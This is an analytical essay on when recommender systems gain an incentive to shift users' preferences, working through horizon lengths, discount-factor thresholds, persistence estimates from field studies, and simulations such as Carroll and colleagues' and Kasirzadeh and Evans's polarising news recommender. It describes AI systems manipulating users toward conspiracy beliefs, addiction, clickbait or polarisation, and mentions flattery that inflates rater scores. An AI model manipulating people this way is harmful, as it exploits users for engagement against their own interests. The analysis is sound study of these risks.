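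She could also stay and click less. The hit-rate formula assumes that her chance of wanting a topic doesn't depend on how often she has recently seen it. If repetition makes her ignore four in ten of the items that match what she wants, the hit rate after narrowing is 0.36 instead of 0.6. The gain falls to 0.16 and γ* rises to 0.926.

According to the Forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would make people more predictable, but recommenders probably aren't doing so yet. The post argues that noise would hide any gain, which would also be small compared with the gain from serving people's present tastes. Noise is a serious problem for an algorithm that learns from one person, but it matters less over many users. A comparison with about 630,000 recommendations in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 0.200 to 0.202, if the clicks were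 independent. A large platform could collect that many quickly. Tracing the rise to recommendations made weeks earlier is much harder, so an experiment that compares whole recommenders seems more likely to find such a gain than an algorithm that learns from individual clicks.

### Narrowing without an incentive

Narrower behaviour is weak evidence that a system has an incentive to narrow it. In the biased-coin example, the user's click rate rises from 0.70 to 0.75 only because the company keeps retraining its model to fit the latest data. The first model predicts 0.70, its use raises the click rate to 0.74, the next model predicts 0.74, and so on. None of these models accounts for its own influence. A model that did would raise the click rate to only 0.77, so three quarters of the total change happens without steering.

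*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies the same kind of mismatch in a contextual bandit, a common type of recommender that learns from each user's responses. The algorithm is designed for fixed preferences, but its recommendations change them, and the paper treats this influence as an unintended side effect. The myopic recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated also narrowed preferences.

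Extreme content may also get more clicks immediately, and if it does, a myopic recommender would show it too. It would be better evidence of an investment if the recommender passed over items the person is likely to click on now and instead showed items that make her later clicks easier to predict.

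## Check whether a longer horizon creates or removes the incentive

In the music case, the recommender gives up reward first and gains it later, so counting more weeks can only make the detour more attractive. Counting more weeks makes clickbait less attractive, because a misleading headline earns a click at once and the loss comes later, when readers stop trusting the feed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use this contrast to explain why some researchers advise short horizons and others long ones.

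Lengthening an agent's horizon can have three effects. First, more kinds of influence become possible, because an agent can't carry out a four-week plan in training if each run lasts three weeks. Second, influence that lowers reward at first has more time to make up the loss. Third, later losses begin to count towards the agent's total reward. Any combination of these effects can apply to one kind of influence, so lengthening the horizon may create an incentive, remove it, or do first one and then the other.

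### When converting Bob pays

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories becomes worthwhile from the third step if leaving him alone yields no reward. Carroll and colleagues describe an example about an AI personal trainer as mathematically identical to Bob's, but in that example inaction yields a reward of 10 per step.

| Horizon H | Converting Bob | Leaving him alone, at 0 a step | Leaving him alone, at 10 a step |
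|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

With either value for inaction, the incentive begins at three steps. The paper's main text puts the boundary above two steps, but one table lists conversion as optimal at every horizon and another from two steps. The main text is right, because a one-step agent would lose 100 by converting Bob. At two steps the policies tie if inaction is worth 0, and a tie is not an incentive under the paper's definition, which requires every optimal policy to change Bob's preferences.

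The payback formula gives the same boundary if we measure both the initial loss and the later gains relative to inaction. When inaction is worth 10 per step, the agent loses 110 on the first step and gains 90 on each later step, so H* = 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2. The break-even discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that some incentives must appear if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers finite problems without randomness in which a person has two preference states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after a change. The agent can cause the change by taking a certain action in a situation it can reach, and nothing can reverse the change.

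Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the long-run average of real-time reward when the agent follows policy π from situation s and preference state θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the change. The theorem requires a policy π and a positive number ε such that

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never cause the change. If this holds, real-time reward creates an incentive to change the person's preferences at every sufficiently long horizon. In the music case with a permanent taste, the left side is 21 − 20 = 1.

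Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the situation where influence is possible, changes the person's preferences, and then follows π. The route takes finitely many steps, so it doesn't affect the long-run average reward. This policy's average is therefore more than ε higher than that of any policy that leaves the preferences alone. Over any long enough horizon h, its total reward is more than εh higher. They find how long h must be for each of the other policies and take the longest.

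That last step assumes a finite set of policies, which is true only of fixed rules that ignore how much time is left. The result still holds for plans that depend on the time left, such as doing something different in the final time step. In a finite problem without randomness, such plans can add only a bounded amount to the total, while the advantage of the change keeps growing with the horizon.

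The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, because its condition contains only long-run averages, in which one-off losses vanish. A 1,000-week detour satisfies the condition as well as a one-week detour.

The theorem also doesn't cover reversible changes. Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system leaves him alone, so the incentive to convert him follows from the direct calculation instead. If the average after the change is no higher than before, the theorem doesn't apply either, though influence may still benefit the system at intermediate horizons.

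### Clickbait and late costs

Suppose an honest article earns 10 units of reward, and clickbait earns 12 from a reader who trusts the feed. Afterwards she is disillusioned, and every later article earns 6. The influence cost is then −2, because the agent gains by influencing her, and the later "gain" is −4 per step. The value of one clickbait article now is

2 − 4γ/(1 − γ),

which is positive only if γ is below 1/3. The usual formula, c/(c + g), also gives 1/3, but here the agents below the threshold are the ones with an incentive.

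A longer horizon discourages clickbait only if the later loss lowers the reward. Initial-preference reward scores every article by the preferences the reader had when she still trusted the feed, so clickbait continues to count as 12 however disillusioned she becomes. Carroll and colleagues find that clickbait is then the best policy at every horizon. A company would have the same problem if its metric didn't fall when readers lost trust, for example because they kept clicking out of habit.

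### An incentive with two boundaries

Carroll and colleagues also construct an example in which the incentive appears and then disappears. In the first step, the system commits itself either to influencing a person at every step or to doing nothing. Doing nothing earns 1 a step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, because the person's preferences change only after the second. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. For horizons longer than two steps, the total from influence is

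−½H² + 11½H − 41.

| Horizon H | Influence | Doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Change not yet possible |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Possible but unprofitable |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Unprofitable |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Profitable |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Profitable |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Profitable |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Unprofitable |
| 20 | −11 | 20 | Unprofitable |

The boundaries are at 2, 6 and 16 steps. Someone who tested the system at horizons of 4 and 20 would find no incentive at either and might wrongly assume there was none in between.

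The boundaries are also sensitive to the rewards. A summary table in the paper lists the later rewards as one unit lower, starting at 8 instead of 9. With those figures, the agent benefits from influence only at horizons from 7 to 12.

Carroll and colleagues list twelve sequences of this kind and expect few real cases to be more complicated. But they also construct one in which the better policy keeps switching as the horizon grows. Influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns a small amount ε at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is ahead by 1 − ε after an odd number of steps and behind by ε after an even number. Both policies average 1 per step in the long run, so the theorem doesn't apply. The switching comes from the cut-off at the end of the horizon. If the agent instead discounts rewards over an infinite horizon, the advantage of influence is 1/(1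 + γ) − ε, which at ε = 0.1 is positive for every discount factor.

### A late loss in the music case

There is always a single threshold when one loss comes first and only gains follow. A later loss can add a second. Suppose, as before, that the week of Band B reduces plays by 10 and then brings 1 extra play a week, but after 50 weeks the user tires of both Band A and Band C. From then on she plays 19 songs a week whatever the recommender does, 1 fewer than if it had left her tastes alone.

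If the recommender takes the detour in week 1, it is ahead by 1 play after 12 weeks and by 40 after 51 weeks. The lead then shrinks, reaching zero at 91 weeks. So the detour puts the recommender ahead over one year but 13 plays behind over two.

For a discounting agent, the value is

V = −10 + (γ − 2γ⁵¹)/(1 − γ),

which is positive only for γ between about 0.911 and 0.982. At γ = 0.95 the detour is worth 6 plays, while at γ = 0.99 it loses 31. The late loss hardly moves the lower threshold, which was 0.909 without it, because an agent that only just breaks even gives almost no weight to anything a year away.

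The number of break-even discount factors can't exceed the number of times the difference in reward changes sign from one period to the next. The basic case has one change, from loss to gain, and this case has two. Repeated losses and gains could produce more, so V has to be calculated over the whole range of discount factors, not just at one.

### Episode length and planning depth

"A horizon of 52 weeks" can mean the *episode length*, where the agent's task ends after week 52, or the *planning depth*, where the agent looks 52 weeks ahead, acts for one week, and then looks 52 weeks ahead again. Carroll and colleagues mostly use the first meaning, but show in an appendix that the best behaviour can differ between the two.

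In the music case, the recommender can avoid the late loss by choosing when to take the detour. If the episode lasts 104 weeks, a detour in week 1 loses 13 plays overall. But a detour in week 54 leaves exactly 50 weeks of gains, for a net gain of 40 plays, because the user's boredom begins after the episode ends. Making the episode longer therefore postpones the detour but doesn't remove the incentive to take it.

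A replanning recommender with a depth of 104 weeks makes the same plan, with the detour in week 54. Each time it replans the following week, the best date is still 53 weeks away, so it never takes the detour.

| Weeks counted | Value of a detour in week 1 | If this is the episode length | If this is the planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | No incentive | No incentive |
| 12 | +1 | Detour in week 1 | Detour at once |
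| 51 | +40 | Detour in week 1 | Detour at once |
| 52 | +39 | Detour in week 2 | Always postpones |
| 91 | 0 | Detour in week 41 | Always postpones |
| 104 | −13 | Detour in week 54 | Always postpones |

The same is true of clickbait. In an episode of several steps, the best policy shows honest news until the last step and then shows clickbait, because losses after the episode ends don't count. A replanning agent with a depth of 1 shows clickbait whenever the reader trusts the feed, but with a depth of 2 or more it always puts clickbait off until a later step and so never shows it.

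A longer planning depth can therefore remove an incentive that a longer episode only moves towards the end of the episode. This matters when the same people keep using the system after an episode ends. The agent leaves them bored or distrustful, and its calculation doesn't include the resulting loss in a later episode.

### Why YouTube tried longer horizons

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that it tested the idea successfully. They cite a 2019 talk by M. Chen about YouTube's recommender for this.

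*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a YouTube test with a broader aim. The existing recommender scored videos by their predicted immediate engagement. The new one used the same network structure and input features but maximised cumulative engagement over a capped number of days. The researchers expected users to benefit if videos likely to lead to longer-term engagement appeared earlier in the list. Less clickbait would fit this aim, but so would stronger viewing habits, and a measure of total engagement can't distinguish between them.

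*Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a later YouTube system whose goal is long-term user satisfaction. The system also estimates the value of what happens after a user abandons a list of recommendations. According to the paper, earlier methods typically set all future reward to zero at that point, which is unrealistic because people come back. This affects the late loss, the third quantity a horizon brings in, because a method that treats every departure as final will exaggerate the loss from annoying someone.

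Longer horizons at Spotify reward habit formation. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says the company's long-term approach rests on the hypothesis that recommendations help to satisfy users by fostering "item-level listening habits". One model predicts whether a user will briefly engage with an item, and a "stickiness" model predicts how strong her later habit will be. A habit may be welcome, and it need not involve a changed preference. But scoring items this way gives the system an incentive to favour those that form habits, which scoring only the next click would not.

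Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical case of this trade-off, in which a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait but creates an incentive to encourage addiction. If the incentive for clickbait exists at planning depths up to 5 and the incentive for addiction starts at 12, a depth between 6 and 11 avoids both. If the incentive for addiction starts at 4, every depth has at least one of the two incentives.

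A "long" horizon can also mean very different periods. Spotify's podcast recommender plans over months, but in one YouTube system, as Maystre and colleagues understand it, the horizon is a single session, which ends when the viewer leaves the app or returns to the home screen. One session may be long enough to show that a thumbnail was misleading, but it is too short to show a gradual loss of trust.

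### Influence at short horizons

Krueger and colleagues, among others, advise keeping systems myopic. Their argument is sound for influence that takes several steps or lowers reward at first. A one-step agent scored by a person's present preferences gains nothing from converting Bob or from a week of Band B, and we can know this without estimating how long the new preferences would last.

Everitt and colleagues give examples in which an agent can gain from influencing a person within a single step, as do Farquhar and colleagues. This can happen when an action changes the person's opinions before the agent collects its reward for that action. It can also happen when the agent is scored by the preferences a person ends up with, which Carroll and colleagues call *final reward*. A one-step agent with this objective would convert Bob, because the converted Bob rates the material at +100. Carroll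 and colleagues compare final reward to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers. The rater judges an answer after reading it, so flattery or a confident tone can raise the score without any planning beyond that answer.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post about designing short-sighted agents, says that nobody knows how to estimate the right fixed limit between these extremes. An agent may be uncompetitive if its limit is too short and deceptive if it is too long.

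A system can also have a longer horizon than its design suggests. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. The score therefore covered many later choices, even though picking the video with the highest score looks myopic. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges to the policy a long-horizon agent would learn.

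The music case shows how this can happen in two rounds. Suppose a recommender picks whichever band has the highest predicted plays over the next 12 weeks. At first it plays Band A to everyone, apart from a few random trials. Users who hear Band B for a week and then return to Band A play 230 songs, compared with 240 for users who stay with Band A, so Band B seems to reduce plays. But the trials also show that users who have heard Band B play more of Band C than of Band A, so the retrained recommender starts giving them Band C. In the next round of data, a week of Band B is followed by 11 weeks of Band C, which totals 241 plays. The recommender now gives every new user a week of Band B and then Band C, even though it never planned a sequence of songs.

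In real systems, predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and companies often filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied how much these factors weaken the influence of either kind of system.

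## Estimate the cost and persistence of influence from data

In the music case, the cost of 10 plays and the gain of 1 play a week are invented. For a real system, researchers have to measure the cost, the gain and the retention. They can measure all three in an experiment by choosing at random whose preferences to shape, ending the influence after a fixed time, and continuing to record people's behavior afterward.

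Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment in which a search engine recorded the queries of nearly 3 million users over five months in 2017. For two months in the middle, it showed half of them fewer of its most prominent ads. Researchers can compare the two groups before the change to check whether they started out alike, and after it ended to measure how much of the effect remained.

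### Measure the cost and the gain

The influence cost is the difference in total reward between the two groups while the shaping lasts, such as the 10 plays lost in the week of Band B.

The gain is harder to measure because it depends on what the recommender does next. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang at Google, 2015) recommends a "post-period" in which both groups receive the same service again. Any remaining difference must come from earlier treatment. This shows whether people have changed, but not how much an agent gains from the change. Suppose a user who has never heard Band B would play 12 songs a week from Band C.

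| | Band A afterwards | Band C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not shaped | 20 | 12 |
| Shaped | 20 | 21 |

If everyone gets Band A in the post-period, the experiment shows no difference. If everyone gets Band C, it shows a difference of 9 plays. The actual gain is 1 play, because the recommender would give each user the band she plays more. Measuring g therefore requires all four groups.

A post-period also produces no results until the treatment ends, which can take months. Hohnhold and colleagues add a comparison during the treatment. Each day they give the same treatment to a fresh random sample of people who normally get the ordinary service, and compare them with people who have had it for weeks. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, so a difference in their behaviour shows the effect of the longer exposure. For ten changes to Google's search advertising, people's willingness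 to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves.

How fast influence builds up can be a poor guide to how long it lasts. For example, while Oberman's adviser with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 cultivates reliance, the gap to the balance level shrinks by 15 per cent a round and halves in 4.3 rounds. When the adviser stops, reliance fades by only 5 per cent a round and takes 13.5 rounds to halve. Someone who estimated retention from the build-up alone would conclude that the influence lasts about a third as long as it does.

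### Fit a half-life

Suppose the difference between the groups is D₁ at one time after the shaping has stopped and D₂ at another, n periods later. If it fades by a constant fraction, then

ρ = (D₂/D₁)^(1/n),

and the half-life is ln 0.5/ln ρ. With more than two measurements, an analyst can plot the logarithm of the difference against time and fit a straight line with slope ln ρ.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), a study of phone use, provides numbers for an example. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. During those weeks, this group spent 56 fewer minutes a day on them than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended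 and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

Retention over three weeks is 12/19, or 0.63, which is equivalent to 0.86 a week and a half-life of 4.5 weeks. The calculation should exclude the 56 minutes because most of the drop from 56 to 19 happened when the payments stopped. Including that figure would give a half-life of under two weeks.

The estimated half-life is sensitive to small errors. It would be 2.8 weeks if the last difference had been 9 minutes instead of 12, and 8.8 weeks if the difference had been 15 minutes.

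Two measurements also can't show whether the effect fades to nothing. The same figures fit a permanent reduction of 10 minutes plus a remainder that fades quickly. If the extra plays in the music case followed this pattern, γ* would be about 0.954, whereas with steady fading at 0.86 a week the detour is never worthwhile. So whether a patient agent benefits from the detour can depend on the part of the curve that most experiments are too short to record.

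### Attrition, drift and novelty

People who dislike the shaping may leave, which makes those who stay look more enthusiastic. Suppose 90 listeners play 22 songs a week and 10 listeners play 2, an average of 20. If a week of Band B drives away the 10, the average rises to 22, although nobody's taste has changed and total plays have fallen from 2,000 to 1,980. Keeping everyone in their original group and counting those who leave as playing nothing corrects this error.

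This is difficult when a company identifies people by browser cookies, because someone who deletes a cookie looks like one person leaving and another arriving. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that their results reflected peculiarities of long-lived cookies, partly because ad quality predicted the effects, and there was no reason for it to predict a bias in cookies.

Tastes and habits also drift without any influence. Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment early in the coronavirus pandemic, when their participants reported spending more time on their phones. Comparing use before and after the payments would have mixed this increase with the effect of the payments. The control group lived through the same months, so comparing against it removes the common trend, but the effect might still be different in an ordinary year.

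People often try something only because it is new, which can look like a new preference. Their interest then collapses within days, so a measurement from the first week after shaping will overstate g. Allcott and colleagues tested for novelty effects in a second treatment, which let people set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and the effect declined only slightly, so they concluded that novelty was unlikely to explain the reduction.

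### Convert the time units

Researchers measure persistence in weeks or years, but a recommender's discount factor usually applies to a single interaction. If a person has N interactions per period, the gain per interaction is g/N and the retention per interaction is ρ^(1/N). The total cost stays the same.

Suppose shaping costs 10 units once and permanently gains 1 unit a day, and the person has 100 interactions a day. The gain per interaction is then 0.01, and

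γ* = 10/(10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.999.

An agent with γ = 0.99 per interaction values all the later gains at 0.99 units, a tenth of the cost, so it leaves the person's preferences alone. Its discount factor compounds to 0.37 over a day, even though 0.99 looks high.

An agent that discounts by interaction also treats people differently depending on how often they use it. If the gain is 1 unit a day for everyone, the threshold for γ is 0.998 for someone with 50 interactions a day and 0.9995 for someone with 200. An agent with γ = 0.999 therefore has an incentive to shape only the lighter user, whose days contain fewer interactions, so that each day's gain is discounted less. If the gain were proportional to use, the threshold would be the same for both.

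In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues estimate that the effective horizon over which a recommender influences a user's hidden state can reach 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At 100 interactions a day, that is 100 days to nearly three years. An agent with an effective horizon that long would need a discount factor γ of 0.9999 to 0.99999.

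Even an agent this patient may fail to notice the benefit of shaping. Mladenov and colleagues point out that the long-term effect of one recommendation is often tiny compared with differences in immediate reward, and that errors in estimating the user's state can hide it. They propose making the agent repeat each choice k times before it may switch. This can multiply the difference in value between a good and a bad choice by up to (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is nearly 100 for k = 100 and γ = 0.9999. The agent loses some reward because it can't switch quickly, but the loss is small if the user's state changes slowly.

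Maystre and colleagues had the same problem with podcasts at Spotify. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. They therefore predicted only how much a user would later listen to the recommended podcast, which reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 in offline experiments. In one live test, their system increased the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days. This increase is not an estimate of g, because the system could raise listening time without changing what anyone liked. It could recommend podcasts that people would stick with, which were often not the ones they were most likely to try.

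### Television advertising

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied weekly sales of 288 American brands from 2010 to 2014. They combined past advertising into a stock, like Nerlove and Arrow's goodwill, and called the fraction retained from one period to the next "carry-over". Companies buy most television slots in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week in which a town sees an advertisement is partly due to chance. The researchers used this variation in place of a randomised experiment.

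For the median brand, 10 per cent more advertising raised sales by only 0.14 per cent in the long run, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without adjustments for differences between stores, seasons and months, the median estimate would have been twice as high.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman's main results assume a weekly carry-over of 0.9, or a half-life of 6.6 weeks. They chose this figure to be in line with earlier research, so it isn't evidence of how long advertising's effect lasts. Their *Supplement to “TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability”* (2021) gives results for values from 0 to 1 and explains why the data can't always determine the carry-over. If advertising has no effect on sales, every value fits equally well and the estimates tend to end up at 0 or 1, so a half-life means little unless the initial effect is clearly above zero.

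Persistence makes influence harder to measure. For the median brand, weekly advertising varied by 41 per cent of its average after the statistical adjustments, but the accumulated stock of advertising varied by only 3 per cent, because high and low weeks cancel out in the total. Researchers who rely on chance variation therefore have little of it to use when influence lasts a long time, and an experiment has to keep the groups apart for months. Companies sometimes have such data already. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, uses a long-running group of Facebook users whom the company keeps out of its tests so that it can measure the tests' cumulative effect.

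In the advertising study, at a profit margin of 30 per cent, the median brand lost about 88 cents of every dollar it spent on a given week's advertising, even counting later sales. More patience would hardly help, since at a carry-over of 0.9 less than a tenth of the effect is left after six months. So firms can keep investing in influence when it doesn't pay. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overestimate how well advertising works or fear for their careers if someone shows that it doesn't.

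### Brand preferences after a move

*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2010) found a much longer-lived effect. It matched the purchases of 38,000 American households to where the shoppers had lived. When people moved to a state where another brand was more popular, about 60 per cent of the gap between the old and new states' buying patterns closed at once. The rest closed so slowly that a year's experience of a brand took 26.5 years to lose half its influence, and the effect of the state people had left was still detectable 50 years later.

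The moves weren't random, so people who moved might already have had unusual tastes. Bronnenberg and colleagues checked this in two ways. People who were about to move bought much the same brands as others in their home state. And a person's former state didn't predict her purchases of brands introduced after she moved.

### Habits and search advertisements

The phone study found a much shorter half-life than the study of brands, but it also suggests that the cost of shaping can continue after the shaping ends. The Hamilton Project's (2026) summary of the experiment notes that habit formation works in both directions, so using something less now also leads to using it less later. If the effect faded steadily, each hour of reduced use during the three weeks of payments led to about 0.9 hours of reduced use afterwards. If listening to music were equally habit-forming, the 10 plays lost in the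 week of Band B would lead to about 9 more lost plays in later weeks, and γ* for a permanent taste would rise from 0.909 to about 0.94. An experiment that recorded reward only during the shaping would miss almost half of the cost.

Allcott and colleagues also asked people to predict their future use. Those due to receive payments correctly expected the habit to persist after the payments ended. But in the three weeks before the payments began, they cut their use by only 12 per cent of the amount they would have if they had fully acted on this knowledge. A seller or an agent could therefore face little resistance even from people who know that a habit is forming.

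Showing fewer search advertisements loses revenue today, but showing more teaches people to ignore them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked before. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Their studies typically treated people for about three months, because a shorter test would have recorded the lost revenue but missed much of the later gain.

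### Persuasion by AI systems

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots differ in how long the effects lasted. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people in Britain discuss political issues with a language model and questioned some of them again a month later. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change in attitude remained, a half-life of about three weeks if the change fades steadily. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, found that a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory and that the reduction did not fade over two months.

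The researchers measured how much people changed their minds, not what a system would lose in approval or engagement by persuading them, so their results help estimate ρ but not c. An experiment could estimate c by randomly assigning an assistant to argue for a view or answer plainly, then comparing people's ratings and how often they return. Without such data, nobody can calculate a break-even discount factor for an assistant rewarded by approval.

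### Beliefs, behaviour and preferences

None of these studies isolates a change in what people want. The persuasion experiments recorded stated beliefs and attitudes, while the phone and advertising studies recorded behaviour. Someone may use her phone less because she enjoys it less, has learned she can manage without it, or has lost the habit of reaching for it. People who stop clicking on poor advertisements may only have learned that the advertisements are poor.

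Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" to mean willingness to pay, and they explicitly include learning. They also cite studies in which people often couldn't pick out their favourite brand in blind taste tests, which suggests that part of their loyalty has little to do with how the product tastes.

As with advertising goodwill, the distinction matters to the agent mainly because it affects how long the gain lasts. A false belief can disappear as soon as someone corrects it, and a constant ρ doesn't describe such a sudden drop. One test is to give both groups the same accurate information and equally easy access to every option after the shaping. If their choices still differ, that is evidence for a change in preference rather than a difference in factual beliefs or convenience.

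### Measured half-lives in the formula

The table applies three half-lives to the music case, first at its usual cost of 10 plays and then at half that cost. The fourth column gives the largest cost an agent could ever recover, as a multiple of the first week's gain.

| Source of the half-life | Half-life | Weekly ρ | Largest recoverable cost | γ* at c = 10 | γ* at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
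| Phone habit, last difference 3 minutes smaller | 2.8 weeks | 0.78 | 4.5 | never pays | never pays |
| Phone habit, as measured | 4.5 weeks | 0.86 | 7 | never pays | 0.945 |
| Phone habit, last difference 3 minutes larger | 8.8 weeks | 0.92 | 13 | 0.977 | 0.890 |
| Television advertising (assumed) | 6.6 weeks | 0.90 | 10 | never pays | 0.909 |
| Brand preferences after a move | 26.5 years | 0.9995 | about 2,000 | 0.910 | 0.834 |

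For the phone habit, an error of 3 minutes a day in one measurement is enough to change the answer at either cost. For brand preferences, precision hardly matters, because any half-life longer than two years puts γ* between 0.909 and 0.915 at a cost of 10. An analyst should therefore measure retention most carefully when the total gain, g/(1 − ρ), is close to the cost.

These thresholds are per week. At 100 interactions a day, 0.945 a week corresponds to about 0.99992 per interaction.

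The bottom row assumes that one week's detour could create a lifelong preference worth 1 play a week, and the study of brands suggests that this would be unusual. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' model, preferences fade slowly because they reflect decades of experience, and for the same reason a short campaign barely moves them. If a brand cuts its price by about 15 per cent for a year, its market share rises from 50 to 56.2 per cent, then falls to 50.1 per cent when the price goes back up. If 30 per cent of the normal price is profit, the extra 0.1 per cent of the market would have to last about two centuries without fading to pay for the price cut.

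## Compare the thresholds with simulation results

In a simulation, researchers write the rules by which people's preferences change. They therefore know the cost, gain and retention, which are hard to measure in real people, and can check whether an agent starts shaping preferences at the threshold the formula gives. The best test would be to train the same agent at several discount factors on both sides of γ* and record where shaping begins. Oberman's calculations for the AI adviser come close, but he computed the best policies directly instead of training an agent to find them. The experiments below did train agents, but each used only one or two discount factors, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the threshold.

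### A patient recommender and a myopic one

In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations, preferences and items are both directions on a circle. An item's engagement value is 1 if it points the same way as the person's preference and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, or list of items, and the person picks one, usually close to her preference.

The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. After seeing a slate, the simulated person expects later slates to contain even more of its most common items. She then tends to adopt preferences that would make her enjoy those slates more. A recommender can therefore move her around the circle by repeatedly showing her content from one region.

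The simulated users start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, especially 270, so a recommender can serve them more reliably there. When recommendations are random, most users drift towards 80. To get the higher engagement available at 270, a recommender has to lead them away from where they would otherwise go.

Carroll and colleagues used the same algorithm to train one recommender with γ = 0 and another with γ = 0.99. The table shows average total engagement over 1,000 simulated interactions, scored under three sets of preferences.

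| Preferences used for scoring | γ = 0 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each step (real-time reward) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The patient recommender, which drove users' preferences towards a single region, earned 31 per cent more real-time reward than the myopic one. Its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The formula predicts the direction of the difference between the two recommenders.

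These totals combine early losses with later gains, so they don't determine the threshold. Suppose each interaction lasts ten steps, like those in the training data, and the patient recommender's whole loss relative to the myopic one falls in the first step. A loss of 0.1 followed by nine gains of 0.21 would produce the observed difference of 1.78, and so would a loss of 1 followed by nine gains of 0.31. If the gains were permanent, γ* would be 0.32 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Training at a few values of γ between 0 and 0.99 would have narrowed this range. Raising γ above 0.99 would have made little difference, because at 0.99 the last of the ten rewards already has a weight of 0.91.

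The myopic recommender's smaller shift looks like a side effect, and it probably lowered the recommender's later reward. When Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for shifting preferences and kept γ at 0, total engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a recommender trained for long-run reward would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The result shows that such training can produce large shifts, but it doesn't show how often real systems would cause them. In another experiment, the recommender was trained only on a model of users learned from past clicks. It earned 6.40 with the simulated users instead of 7.49, but its score by their initial preferences was even lower, at −1.24. The recommender could therefore learn to shift preferences from an imperfect model of users.

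### Showing people the other side first

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a news recommender that shows a person 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns 1 unit of reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. A "strong left" reader clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each time she sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing ones is multiplied by a random "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1, but the probability can't exceed 0.75. The same applies in reverse to right-wing readers. This rule simplifies a finding by Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

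The trained recommender treated left-wing readers in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them left-wing and centrist articles to identify their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, and by then they had become more left-wing. It did the opposite with right-wing readers, and it used the same strategies on readers who weren't part of its training. Centrist readers mostly got centrist articles.

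The basic formula predicts this pattern. Showing the strong-left reader one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks at that step but gains 0.4(p − 1) clicks in every later step, where p is the polarisation factor, because the change in preferences is permanent. For the centrist reader the gain is zero, because nothing the recommender shows changes her preferences.

The threshold depends on p, and the paper specifies only that its average is above 1. The next table gives the results for four possible values of p, treating p as constant and assuming the recommender already knows the reader is strongly left-wing. Showing her only left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks in 30 steps.

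| Polarisation factor p | Gain per step from one right-wing article | Fewest steps for it to pay | γ* without an end date | Best number of right-wing articles in 30 steps | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.008 | 39 | 0.974 | 0 | 12 |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 17 | 0.938 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.882 | 7 | 18.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.789 | 4 | 19.9 |

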